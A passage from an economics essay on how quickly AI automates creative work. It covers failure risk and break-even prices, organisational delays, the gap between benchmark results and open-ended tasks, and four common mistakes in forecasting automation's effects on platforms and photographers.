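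Lower AI prices alone would hardly change the order in which buyers automate creative work, because AI already costs so little compared with people. In the earlier examples, the break-even risk was 17.8% for the $10 blog image and 2.65% for the large campaign's photograph. If AI images became 13 times cheaper, these would rise only to about 18.0% and 2.7%.

The delay depends mostly on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If the risk is the same for both jobs and halves every year, it takes about 2.7 years to get from the first limit to the second. If it halves every three months, it takes about eight months. Cheaper AI can shorten the delay indirectly, since a buyer can afford to generate twenty versions and use another model to check each one for mistakes. How much that reduces failures in creative work is an open question.

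Organisations may change much more slowly than the software. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. In advertising, the equivalent delays might come from legal review, client approval and agencies' contracts with photographers.

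They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Epoch AI got a similar result in November 2026, when it gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees. Benchmark questions have known answers, but a client may not know what makes an annual report good until she reads a bad one. The risk of failure could therefore fall much faster on benchmarks than in premium creative work.

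Most of the evidence from creative markets suggests that the speed of automation depends on the software for cheap work and on organisations for expensive work. A café owner can replace a stock photograph in a minute without asking anyone, and clients on freelance platforms were posting fewer jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release. A broadcaster, however, is tied to an annual contract. The heavy AI spenders in Ramp's data took six to twelve months to show much growth in staff, perhaps because they were still learning where the tools helped.

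The European Commission is an exception because it had enough work and staff to adopt machine drafts before many smaller buyers did. Forecasters should therefore estimate the delay separately for each kind of buyer. A single estimate for the whole premium tier would average the delay of an advertising agency that already makes its own pictures with that of a law firm that has never tried machine translation.

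### Four mistakes that distort the forecast

A platform can shrink faster than its market. Suppose clients cut their postings on a site from 100 writing jobs a month to 70, giving 15 of the missing jobs to AI and 15 to freelancers they met there and now pay directly. The platform has lost 30% of its jobs, but human writers have lost only 15%. A falling share of spending can also overstate a decline. The platforms' share in Stevens's data had been falling since 2021, but the amount companies paid them had started falling only by the third quarter of 2024. Some of the earlier fall in the share came from growth in the companies' other spending.

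A company's financial trouble can be mistaken for an effect of automation. Getty's bankruptcy had much more to do with debt and a lawsuit than with the fall in its creative sales. Forecasters should use sales by product line, because those don't depend on how much the company borrowed.

Output can rise even when lower prices reduce spending. If clients used to buy 100 articles at $300 and now buy 150 at $160, spending has fallen by 20% while the number of articles has risen by 50%. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* quotes OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, as saying that when something becomes cheaper, "people might buy more of it". Statisticians calculate real output by adjusting spending for changes in price, so if their price index misses the cheaper articles, they will record a fall in output that never happened. Pictures that buyers make for themselves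 are even harder to count, because no sale appears in the statistics when, for example, a café owner generates a menu illustration.

Surveying only the premium sellers who are still working can make their tier look safe when it isn't. Suppose ten photographers each earn $100,000 a year from advertising work, and AI then takes 30% of that work. If three of them quit and the other seven share what is left, each of the seven still earns $100,000, and a survey of working photographers would find no loss. To detect the loss, researchers have to start with a list of everyone who sold premium work before AI arrived and find out what happened to those who stopped.
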